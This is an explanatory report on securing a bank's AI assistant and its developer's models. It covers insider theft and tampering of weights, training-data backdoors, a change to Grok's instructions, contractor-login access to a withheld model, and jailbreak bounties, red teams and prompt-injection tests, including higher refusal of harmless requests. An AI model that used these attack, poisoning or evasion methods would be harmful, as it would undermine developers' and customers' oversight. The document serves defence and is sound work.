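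The simulated misusers also follow scenarios that the designers wrote, and a detector may learn to recognise those scenarios instead of misuse in general. Real misuse can look like ordinary work. The police officers searched for ex-partners with the same tool they used for real cases, and often gave a plausible reason. High scores on synthetic data therefore do not show that a detector would work in a real organisation. Before relying on a detector, the bank could test it on the bank's own logs without acting on the alarms, while authorised testers made improper searches of dummy accounts.

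### How much monitoring is fair to staff?

Heavy monitoring can harm the people it covers. If the bank analyses everything employees type into the assistant, it will collect questions about illness, pay disputes and trade unions, which an administrator could misuse. Employees may also stop asking for help or switch to tools the bank does not supervise. If misuse is as rare as in the bank example, nearly everyone who is suspected will be innocent.

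But customers also have a claim to privacy, and they cannot choose which employees may open their records. Without search logs, the woman in Katy might have had little more than a suspicion that her ex-husband was tracking her.

The bank can protect customers without monitoring everything its staff do. It needs to know who opened which customer's record, when and for which enquiry, but it does not need to keep a permanent copy of every question an employee asks about their own work. It can tell staff what it records and require a second person's approval before anyone reads an employee's full conversations.

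Limiting access can also reduce the need for monitoring. A lawyer at the Institute for Justice argues that the fundamental problem with licence-plate readers is that they give every officer private information about people's movements. Keeping less data also limits the harm from misuse. Flock is cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026), so an officer who misuses the system will usually find a week of someone's movements instead of a month.

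## What stops a developer's own staff from stealing or altering a model?

The bank can limit what its own employees do with the assistant, but the hosted model behind it belongs to an AI developer. Depending on their access, some of the developer's staff could copy model weights or trade secrets, change how the live model behaves for every customer at once, or plant hidden behaviour during training.

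| Harm | Who can do it | When it takes effect | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Staff who train or run the model, and administrators of the servers that store it | As soon as the copy leaves | No |
| Copying trade secrets | Most engineers and researchers | As soon as the files or the person leaves | No |
| Changing a live model's behaviour | Staff who edit its standing instructions or release its software | Within minutes | Yes, by restoring the old version |
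| Planting hidden behaviour | Staff who choose training data, write training code or run fine-tuning | When the trigger appears, perhaps months later | Only after somebody finds it |

Contractors with the same access can do the same things.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection against theft, each including all the controls of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff.

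| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
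| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels designed to defend against insiders. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a developer that has only reached SL2. An employee recruited or blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against than a disgruntled one, and probably calls for SL4 or SL5.

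The levels reflect expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats.

RAND's levels also cover only theft. RAND deliberately left out tampering, such as poisoned training data, so a developer could meet SL3 and still be exposed to an employee who rewrites the model's instructions.

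### Where developers stand

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it would take to make that level available by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The model would be kept on a network with no outside connections, with its weights in even more isolated "weight enclaves" inside that network. People could enter the rooms around the enclaves only in pairs.

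The task force behind the draft doubts that any developer will reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Outside assessments of developers' current security differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3, but Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, put the leading companies at roughly that level. Companies may have improved between the two, or the assessments may reflect different judgements. A leader of the SL5 task force noted in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, that there was no public statement of the developers' levels.

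Developers' promises about insiders are also unclear. EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary, reports that in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". This implies the standard still covered ordinary employees, but not the people best placed to steal a model.

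Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers the ASL standards in an appendix. The 2025 exclusion is therefore an unreliable guide to what Anthropic promises today. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

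In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch wished that OpenAI would state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. If that critique is right, the framework did not make clear which insiders it covered. That may change, because Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. A customer such as the bank could ask each developer whether its controls are meant to stop an engineer with access to the weights, a contractor, a recruited spy and a senior executive.

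### Fewer copies, fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and the least protected copy determines how hard the theft is. At SL2, RAND wants weights kept only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3, the developer keeps them in a central store on dedicated machines. According to the speaker in *Security*, some researchers' laptops still held weights in 2025.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps a few dozen or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface makes limiting access less disruptive. Most researchers need to run, test or adjust the model, and software can let them do so without letting them copy the weights.

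### Two people to open the lock

Two-person approval prevents any employee from copying or moving the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues require it for important operations on the most sensitive models, and want at least one of the two people to come from a small, specially vetted group of custodians.

Their draft recommends enforcing the rule with cryptography or an approval system. With cryptography, the developer can split the key k that decrypts the weights into two shares:

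k = s₁ + s₂

The developer splits the key into two shares by picking s₁ at random and setting s₂ to the key minus s₁, using arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed maximum like the hours on a clock. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. An approval button is weaker because whoever administers the software may be able to bypass it. The shares should be kept on separate physical devices, since one thief satisfied LiteLLM's approval rule with two stolen tokens.

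Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop two dishonest people from working together. Suppose 20 people can approve access, one of them is a thief, and each of the others has an independent 0.5% chance of being willing to help. If the thief can choose the approver and knows whom to ask, the chance of finding a willing helper is 1 − 0.995¹⁹, or about 9%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance falls to 0.5%, provided the thief can't keep cancelling requests until a willing colleague is picked. Where the thief can choose, cutting the group to five people would reduce the chance from 9% to 2%.

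### Protecting the weights while they are in use

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator of an ordinary server could copy them at that moment. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this:

1. The chip sends a signed report that identifies it and the software it is running.
2. A separate key service compares the report with a list of approved chips and programs.
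3. If they match, the service releases the key to that chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server cannot read.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the right next step was confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a model while it runs, although the technology was not ready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip.

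An insider could also get a harmful program onto the approved list, or combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. The SL5 draft therefore bans staff from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. They must submit each program for testing and signing before it can run there.

### Slowing the copy down

Weights are very large files, while the text a model produces is small. A developer can therefore install hardware that limits how much data leaves the enclave each second. The time needed to copy a file of size S at a maximum rate B is:

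t = S ÷ B

Copying a terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second, but less than 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

The limit only delays a theft, so it helps only if somebody is monitoring and detects the transfer before it finishes. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting the transfer each day. A thief using the full permitted rate would then have about an 8% chance of finishing undetected. Using a tenth of that rate would take 116 days, and even if this cut the daily chance of detection to 2%, the thief would have only about a 10% chance of finishing undetected.

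The limit has to apply to the enclave as a whole, because ten connections at one megabyte a second each would cut the time to little more than a day. A thief might also accept a less precise copy of the weights, and a copy a quarter of the size would take 2.9 days at one megabyte a second in total.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on how fast data can leave the enclave. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Whether a limit is practical depends on how the developer uses the model. One megabyte a second is about a million characters of English text, which is plenty for a research team but may be too little for a service with many millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's internal reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would reduce the amount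 of data sent.

They also acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become impractical, because staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. Anyone carrying a disk alone could steal it, so the rule about working in pairs has to cover the journey too.

### An engineer who took the plans

A bandwidth limit does little to protect trade secrets, because the files that contain them can be small. At the limit of one megabyte per second, a gigabyte of design documents would take 17 minutes to copy out.

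Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents about the chips, networking and software Google uses to train AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. That is about three files a day, which might be too few to trigger an alarm for unusually large transfers. Google Cloud is also Google's own service, so blocking outside websites might not have helped. A better rule would have distinguished company accounts from personal ones.

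Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. By then they had been in his personal account for months, so cancelling his work login when he resigned would have been too late. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports an allegation that an intern used Ding's identity card while Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was in the office. Comparing door records with the locations of his logins might have exposed this.

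Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before the first upload, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Thiergart and colleagues want vetting to continue after hiring and to be stricter for staff with more access, from basic checks at the lowest of five tiers to interviews with employees and their references at the top two. They are not sure a private company can vet people well enough to catch a state's spies, and suggest governments may have to help.

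A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the verdict in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. In September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

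An insider can steal some secrets without copying a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable research method. The main protection is to limit who learns the method, which slows research because colleagues can't freely share what works.

### Who changed Grok's instructions?

A few sentences can be enough to change how a live model behaves. On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised, the same explanation it had given for an incident in February.

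In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for changes to Grok's instructions. It promised extra checks on employees and began publishing the instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes the admission. Because the explanation comes from xAI itself, it is hard to judge whether the problem was one employee or a weak process.

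A review is a much stronger layer if the live system rejects any instructions that lack a second person's digital signature. A separate program can also check every minute whether the hash of the instructions in use matches that of the approved version, and restore the approved version if it doesn't. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for problems, but only if the published version is the one the chatbot is using.

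The Grok change was easy to notice because it produced strange answers in public. An employee who told a model to recommend one company's products slightly more often might go undetected for much longer. The developer would have to find the change in its records rather than in the model's answers.

### Tampering during training

Hidden behaviour is harder to remove than a bad instruction because it is in the weights. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor, and ordinary tests may never trigger it. An employee has an advantage over an outsider because they may be able to add documents after the filters have run and may know which tests will be run on the finished model.

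The developer can treat training data and training code like any other software release, with pinned hashes and a second person's approval for every change. But the reviewer may mistake a poisoned dataset for a good one. People who did not train the model should therefore test it, and they should keep some of their tests private.

### A contractor's login

Outsiders can sometimes use a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. They reportedly gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and were still using it two weeks later, though not for hacking.

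Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the report's details. The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access probably happened.

Two-person approval and bandwidth limits on the weights would not have prevented this, because the contractor was supposed to be able to use the model. Tying access to one person's physical security key and to the computers at the contractor's office would have been more useful. The developer can also cut off a borrowed login as soon as it finds out, which is impossible with copied weights.

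### When the person in charge is the threat

Senior staff are the hardest insiders to stop because they may be able to change the controls. A head of security could raise the bandwidth limit or appoint a friend as an approver. A chief executive without a password for any of these systems can still order somebody who has one to make an exception, and dismiss anyone who refuses.

Some proposals still leave much of the power with insiders. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders oversees the rules. These people may be the best informed, but they can't check one another independently if they all answer to the same chief executive.

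Splitting authority means giving somebody outside the chain of command a veto. For example, the developer could require three approvals to weaken a control on the weights: one from the team that runs the model, one from the security team and one from a person whom only the board can dismiss. The system could also notify the whole board, then wait 72 hours before making the change. Staff could still tighten a control or shut the system down immediately, so the delay would not hold up an emergency response.

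Outside auditors can discover that a company doesn't follow its own rules, but they need to see original records and test controls without warning, because a dishonest executive could prepare a misleading summary. Who chooses the auditors also matters. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. However, a review of reports is a less thorough test than an attempt to steal the weights.

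Auditors visit only occasionally, and they need access that somebody could misuse. The forum member in the Mythos case reportedly worked for a company that evaluated Anthropic's models. An auditor checking the approval rules can work from logs and settings, without access to the model.

Employees are often the first to know when an executive orders an improper exception. They are more likely to report it if they can go directly to the board or a regulator and the company can't punish them for it. Secrecy agreements can hinder such reports. The SL5 draft imposes stricter confidentiality duties, including restrictions after they leave, on people with more access, who would also see the most serious abuses. The agreements should therefore explicitly allow them to report wrongdoing to a named outside body equipped to keep the technical details secret.

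## Which controls work against all three threats, and which against only one?

Outsiders, compromised suppliers and insiders start with different access, so a control that stops one may do nothing against another. For example, a filter on customers' questions does not stop an administrator who can switch it off. The table gives a judgement of each control's main effect on each threat if the condition in the last column holds.

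| Control | Outsider | Compromised supplier | Insider | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Prevent | Do nothing | Do nothing | The attacker cannot reconfigure or bypass them |
| Identity checks and access tiers | Prevent | Do nothing | Do nothing | The person using the account is the one the company vetted |
| Signatures and pinned versions | Do nothing | Prevent | Detect | The signer is honest and the approved version was safe |
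| Sandboxing | Contains | Contains | Does nothing | The attacker cannot change the sandbox's settings |
| Two-person approval | Contains | Does nothing | Prevents | Two separate people approve, with separate credentials |
| Random audits of staff activity | Do nothing | Do nothing | Detect | Auditors can recognise an improper action |
| Narrow permissions | Contain | Contain | Contain | The attacker cannot widen them |
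| Egress control | Contains | Contains | Contains | No permitted destination can carry the data out |
| Independent logs | Detect | Detect | Detect | The attacker cannot alter them, and somebody reads them |
| Fast revocation of credentials | Contains | Contains | Contains | The company knows which credentials to cancel |

These conditions often fail because an attacker gains more control than the designer expected. LiteLLM (2026) announced in November that it had stopped signing releases with a stored key, so attackers can no longer steal one. But the October attacker did not need to steal a key, because LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version.

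### The pattern and its exceptions

The right controls depend largely on the access an attacker starts with. An outsider lacks authority, so companies filter outsiders' requests and restrict what their accounts can do. A tampered component already runs inside the system, so companies verify components before installing them and isolate them afterwards. An insider already has permission to act, so companies divide authority and hold people accountable for how they use it.

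Planted instructions, such as those hidden in an email, don't fit this pattern. Their author is an outsider, but access tiers don't stop the attack because it needs no account, and adaptive attackers beat most detectors. Isolating the model that reads the email is more reliable, much as a company would isolate an untrusted tool server. A malicious tool description is also an exception. It comes from a supplier, but a detector designed to catch strangers' instructions might still flag it. What an attacker can already reach is therefore a better guide to choosing controls than who the attacker is.

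Narrow permissions, egress control, independent logs and fast revocation help against all three threats because they do not depend on recognising an attack in advance. If a refund token can pay out no more than £100, that limit applies equally to a dishonest customer, an altered gateway and a corrupt administrator, as long as none of them can change it. Even with these controls, an employee may be able to look up a neighbour without exceeding their permissions, and stolen data can leave through a website that staff need for their work.

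Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows why permissions and credentials matter in attacks through suppliers. Many of the cloud incidents that made the news in 2025 resulted from weak authentication or accounts with more access than they needed. In data from inside suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still unfixed after almost eight months. Verizon notes that cloud permission settings are so detailed that busy staff can rarely work out the least access a task needs.

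### Counting the failures behind one refund

Reliability engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of failures that together allow a particular harm. If a set contains only the failure of one control, that failure alone allows the harm.

Suppose an early version of the bank's assistant keeps its refund rule in the gateway. The rule allows refunds only to the account that made the original charge, but the payment system pays whatever the gateway requests. The gateway also writes the refund log, which its administrators store. A clerk reviews the log every day, while the bank can still recall a payment. The fraud succeeds if money goes to a criminal's account and the clerk doesn't notice.

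An outsider could plant an instruction in a customer's email, but the attack would succeed only if four controls all failed: the email detector, the model's training, the refund rule and the clerk's review.

A criminal could instead tamper with a release of the gateway software. Only one control, the bank's checking of new releases, has to fail for this to work. The altered gateway can then skip the refund rule, request the payment itself and leave it out of the log.

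A dishonest gateway administrator could rewrite the rule, send a refund to a friend and delete the log entry. No control has to fail, because the bank gave the administrator all the necessary permissions. An outsider can get the same permissions by defeating only the protection on the administrator's login, so the smallest set of controls an outsider must defeat contains one control, not four.

The bank then moves the refund rule into the payment system, which a separate payments team runs. It also has the payment system write its own record of each refund and immediately send that record to storage that the audit team controls. The table shows how many controls have to fail on each route.

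| Route to the fraudulent refund | Early version | After moving the rule | After moving the logs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants an instruction in an email | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outsider steals a gateway administrator's login | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Supplier's gateway release contains malicious code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gateway administrator commits the fraud | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The bank has the same controls as before, but neither the gateway nor its administrators can now defeat all of them. The source of the log matters as much as where the bank stores it, because if the altered gateway still wrote the entries, the audit team would be storing a false record securely.

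Members of the payments team remain a weak point because one of their administrators could change the refund rule, leaving only the clerk's review. If someone from another team had to approve changes to the rule, there would be two checks instead of one. The bank should also check who runs its login system. If one person can reset passwords for the gateway, payments and audit teams, that person may be able to act as a member of all three.

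The count is most useful for finding routes where an attack can succeed after only one control fails, or none. It does not measure how likely each control is to fail, so the bank still needs miss rates to compare the remaining routes.

### When a stolen token changes the threat

A stolen token makes an outsider look like an insider. If a criminal copies the token of a bank employee who handles refunds, the login check accepts it because it is valid, and the criminal's requests look like ordinary staff work. The log records the employee's name, so the bank may suspect the employee.

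This is a common way for an attack to develop. Verizon found that credential misuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%, excluding breaches caused by errors or by staff misusing their access.

Such an attack can also involve a supplier. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers obtained customers' tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer-records service Salesforce, and used them to take those customers' data from Salesforce. The attackers were outsiders, but Salesforce received valid tokens from a connection its customers had approved.

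Controls designed for insiders can also help when an outsider steals an employee's credentials. An auditor who asks an employee about a strange search may learn that she never made it. Two-person approval, short-lived tokens and tokens tied to the employee's own computer also limit what the thief can do. Verizon recommends paying special attention to service and machine accounts, which future AI agents are likely to use. An agent that holds credentials therefore needs the same limits as any other privileged account.

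How much a second credential helps depends on how hard each one is to obtain. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that sends each reading over three encrypted channels and accepts the value that at least two agree on. If all three channels share a key, an attacker who finds it can forge the readings. If each channel has its own key, the attacker has to find two. Let τ be the chance that a certain amount of searching finds one key. The chance that the same amount finds two is then:

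P(two keys) ≈ τ² ÷ 2

An attacker with a 2% chance of finding one key has a 0.02% chance of finding two with the same total effort. But an attacker who can try every possible key needs just twice the effort to be certain of finding both. A second key therefore greatly strengthens a good system but does little for a weak one. A second approver's token likewise adds little if one break-in could expose both tokens.

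An outsider can also pressure a real insider into helping. One of Verizon's data contributors, which monitors almost 270,000 work computers, found that about one employee in 500 had used a work device to access material that could expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content. A token tied to a computer doesn't protect against a blackmailed employee, because both the user and the computer are authorised. Narrow permissions and a second approver still protect against this threat.

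### Controls that create new risks

Some controls gather keys or data in one place, which attracts attackers. LiteLLM's gateway can hold the keys to more than 100 model providers. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key. Of those, 191 required no authentication at all. The scan did not cover gateways on companies' internal networks, which may be better or worse protected.

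Monitoring can also expose the secrets it should protect. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a flaw in how its gateway logged the results of customers' own safety checks. If a check returned the whole request, the gateway could copy access keys into spending logs and performance records, where anyone allowed to read those records could see the keys.

Masking the keys can also make a gateway less reliable. In August, LiteLLM began running its gateway's records of failed requests through a tool that hides credentials. The tool duplicated parts of each record, so the records roughly doubled in size with every retry. In September, one customer's model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. The customer's gateways ran out of memory, and thousands of requests failed. The bank should therefore test both whether a control stops attacks and how it behaves when other parts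 of the system break.

Security software often has broad access too, so attackers can use it to get in, as they did with the scanner in the March attack on LiteLLM.

Using several suppliers can protect payments but put customers' data at greater risk. Suppose the bank asks models from three suppliers to vote on each refund, and pays only if at least two approve. One compromised supplier cannot approve a false refund alone, but it can copy every record the bank sends it.

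Gashi and colleagues worked out this trade-off for their motor controller. Suppose five encryption products are on the market and one has a hidden flaw that an attacker knows about. The designer can't tell which one it is. The number of products the designer uses affects the risks as follows:

| Products used across the three channels | Chance that the attacker can read messages | Chance that the attacker can forge accepted messages |
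|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 40% | 20% |
| Three | 60% | 0% |

Using two products is worse than using one, because it doubles the risk of a leak without reducing the risk of forgery. In this example, using three is worthwhile if a forgery would do more than twice as much harm as a leak. That would often be true for a machine that could injure someone. The bank might decide differently, since a leak of customers' records could do far more harm than a few false refunds.

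Emergency access weakens the separation of duties by design. If the payment system fails on a Sunday, the bank may want one engineer to repair it without waiting for a second approver. But if the emergency account can change both the refund rule and the logs, its holder can commit the refund fraud without any other control failing. The bank can let this account restart systems and switch off features, but block it from raising limits or altering records. It can also alert the audit team whenever someone uses the account, and cancel the access after an hour.

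### How common is each threat?

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches that took place between November 2024 and October 2025. Its categories match the three threats only roughly. The table also gives figures for finance and insurance from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

| Threat | Closest category | All breaches | Finance and insurance | What else the category includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
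| Outsider | External attacker | 88% | 88% | Attacks through suppliers, and attacks by former employees |
| Compromised supplier | Third-party involvement | 48% | 34% | Attacks that exploit accidental flaws in suppliers' products |
| Insider | Misuse of access | Just under 4% | Not listed | Staff who break data rules for convenience |

The external and third-party figures overlap because Verizon records who carried out an attack separately from how they got in. A criminal who breaks in through a supplier is still an external attacker. The supplier counts as the attacker only if it initiated the incident.

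Third-party involvement rose from 30% of breaches in the previous report to 48%, but tampering may not have increased by the same amount. The category also includes breaches of suppliers that store a victim's data and attacks on accidental flaws in software the victim bought.

Verizon attributes 12% of breaches to people inside the organisation, but most of these were mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person. Only 766 involved misuse of access. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse cases, such as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. That leaves about 300 cases, just over 1% of all breaches, with other motives such as money or a grudge.

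The true share of insider misuse is probably higher, because companies cannot report misuse they never detect. Verizon's figure fell from nearly 8% in the 2024 report to under 4%. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in which organisations supplied data and how well they could detect insiders. It also collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups, and these external attacks lower the insider share even if the number of insider cases stays the same.

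Breach figures can depend heavily on the choice of sources. Verizon, for example, attributes 100% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses to external attackers, although small firms surely make mistakes and sometimes employ dishonest people. Almost 99% of the small-business incidents in the data were confirmed breaches, compared with about 70% of incidents overall. The sample probably leans towards cases that attackers made public.

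Verizon's definition of a breach requires the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. It therefore also leaves out some harms that matter for AI systems, such as a false refund that leaks no records or a secret change to a model's instructions.

In an appendix to the full report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat its percentages as probabilities. The 34% figure for finance describes successful breaches that were detected and reported, not the bank's chance of a breach involving a supplier. Martin-Vegue suggests starting with such figures, then adjusting them for the organisation's own history, security tests and missing controls.

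A rare threat may still deserve attention if it could do great damage. Verizon notes that a malicious employee can sometimes cause at least as much harm as an external attacker, especially with privileged access. Limits on administrators may therefore be worth more to the bank than one would expect from the 4% figure.

### What a small organisation should do first

Consider a company with 20 staff, one hosted model and no security team. The following order is a judgement, which gives priority to cheap steps that help against several threats:

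1. Give everyone their own login, require a second proof of identity and delete accounts that nobody uses.
2. Limit what the assistant and its keys can do. Put a spending limit on each key, and have the payment provider enforce the limit on payments.
3. List every key and who can cancel it, then practise replacing one.
4. Use few outside components, pin their versions and install urgent security repairs quickly.
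5. Keep backups and copies of the logs in an account that the everyday administrator cannot change.
6. Require a second person to approve large payments and any weakening of a control. If the company has only one administrator, the owner can be the second person.
7. Review recent activity when someone with access to sensitive data leaves.

*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, supports starting with accounts and permissions. It highlights Verizon's finding that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges did not involve exploiting a software flaw. Reviews when someone leaves are last on the list because they are needed only occasionally, but they take little time, and Verizon says they have caught numerous breaches.

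If the company runs its own gateway or another system that anyone can reach over the internet, urgent software repairs should move to the top of the order, alongside securing the logins. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 26% of small-business breaches and through misused credentials in 13%. A company that uses only hosted services can leave more of the repair work to its suppliers.

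The company can put off building classifiers, scanning models for backdoors and buying software to detect rogue employees. The developer of a hosted model may already run classifiers, and the company cannot scan a model whose files it does not have. The company has only 20 staff, so the owner can check each week's refunds and permission changes by hand.

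## How can a layered defence be tested?

The bank could test each layer separately, but the scores would not add up to a score for the whole defence. Layers often miss the same attacks, and McKenzie and colleagues showed that an attacker can beat them one at a time.

Flaws that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, and the combination worked about half the time. If separate teams had tested the software and the model, each might have reported only a minor problem.

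### What a test of the whole needs

Testers should attack the system in the form customers use. Many published results come from versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the released product, and notes that the scores cover only one layer. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both companies relaxed some outer safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Such tests show how a model behaves once other layers have failed, but not how often attacks on the whole product succeed.

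Attackers in a test should be free to adapt, and the test report should state how many attempts, how much time and what access they had. In Gray Swan's test of planted instructions, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated attacker could make far more than 15 attempts.

A test also has to count how often the defences block harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent both harmful and harmless requests to a version of Astra with safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, which makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

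### Bounties and hired attackers

A bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. In Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. Participants tried to get past the classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that there were 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, and that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and two used several different jailbreaks. A bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have given those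 last two teams no reason to take part, even though a criminal could also use several jailbreaks to get all eight answers.

The rules of a bounty determine what it tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one product and asked participants for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. It therefore did not test attacks spread over several conversations or accounts. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which helps keep working attacks out of circulation. However, the announcement gave no results, so customers cannot tell what the bounty has found.

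Anthropic runs a standing bounty on its released models and also uses it to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. The bank could do the same, because an attack that succeeds but sets off an alarm within minutes is less serious than one nobody notices.

Companies can also hire expert attackers, known as a red team. Four private firms tested Astra through a special connection that let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could also see the model's internal reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws. OpenAI says it then added protections against them. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing took about 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The firms and OpenAI may have got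 different results because they differed in access, computing power or what they counted as a success.

### Exercises that start inside

An assumed-breach exercise starts as if an attacker has already got past the outer defences. Testers don't have to steal a password first, and they learn whether the remaining layers can stop or detect someone inside.

To test its defences against a compromised supplier, the bank could plant a harmless package, disguised as a routine update, in its internal software library. When somebody installs the package, it only tries to send a message to a server the bank owns. The security team records whether version pinning kept the package out, whether egress control blocked the message and how long staff took to find every copy.

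The bank can also simulate a supplier's breach without installing anything. The organiser announces that last night's gateway release was malicious, and staff have to find the affected servers, replace the keys and restore a safe version. The October attack on LiteLLM suggests a target of under three hours for replacing the keys.

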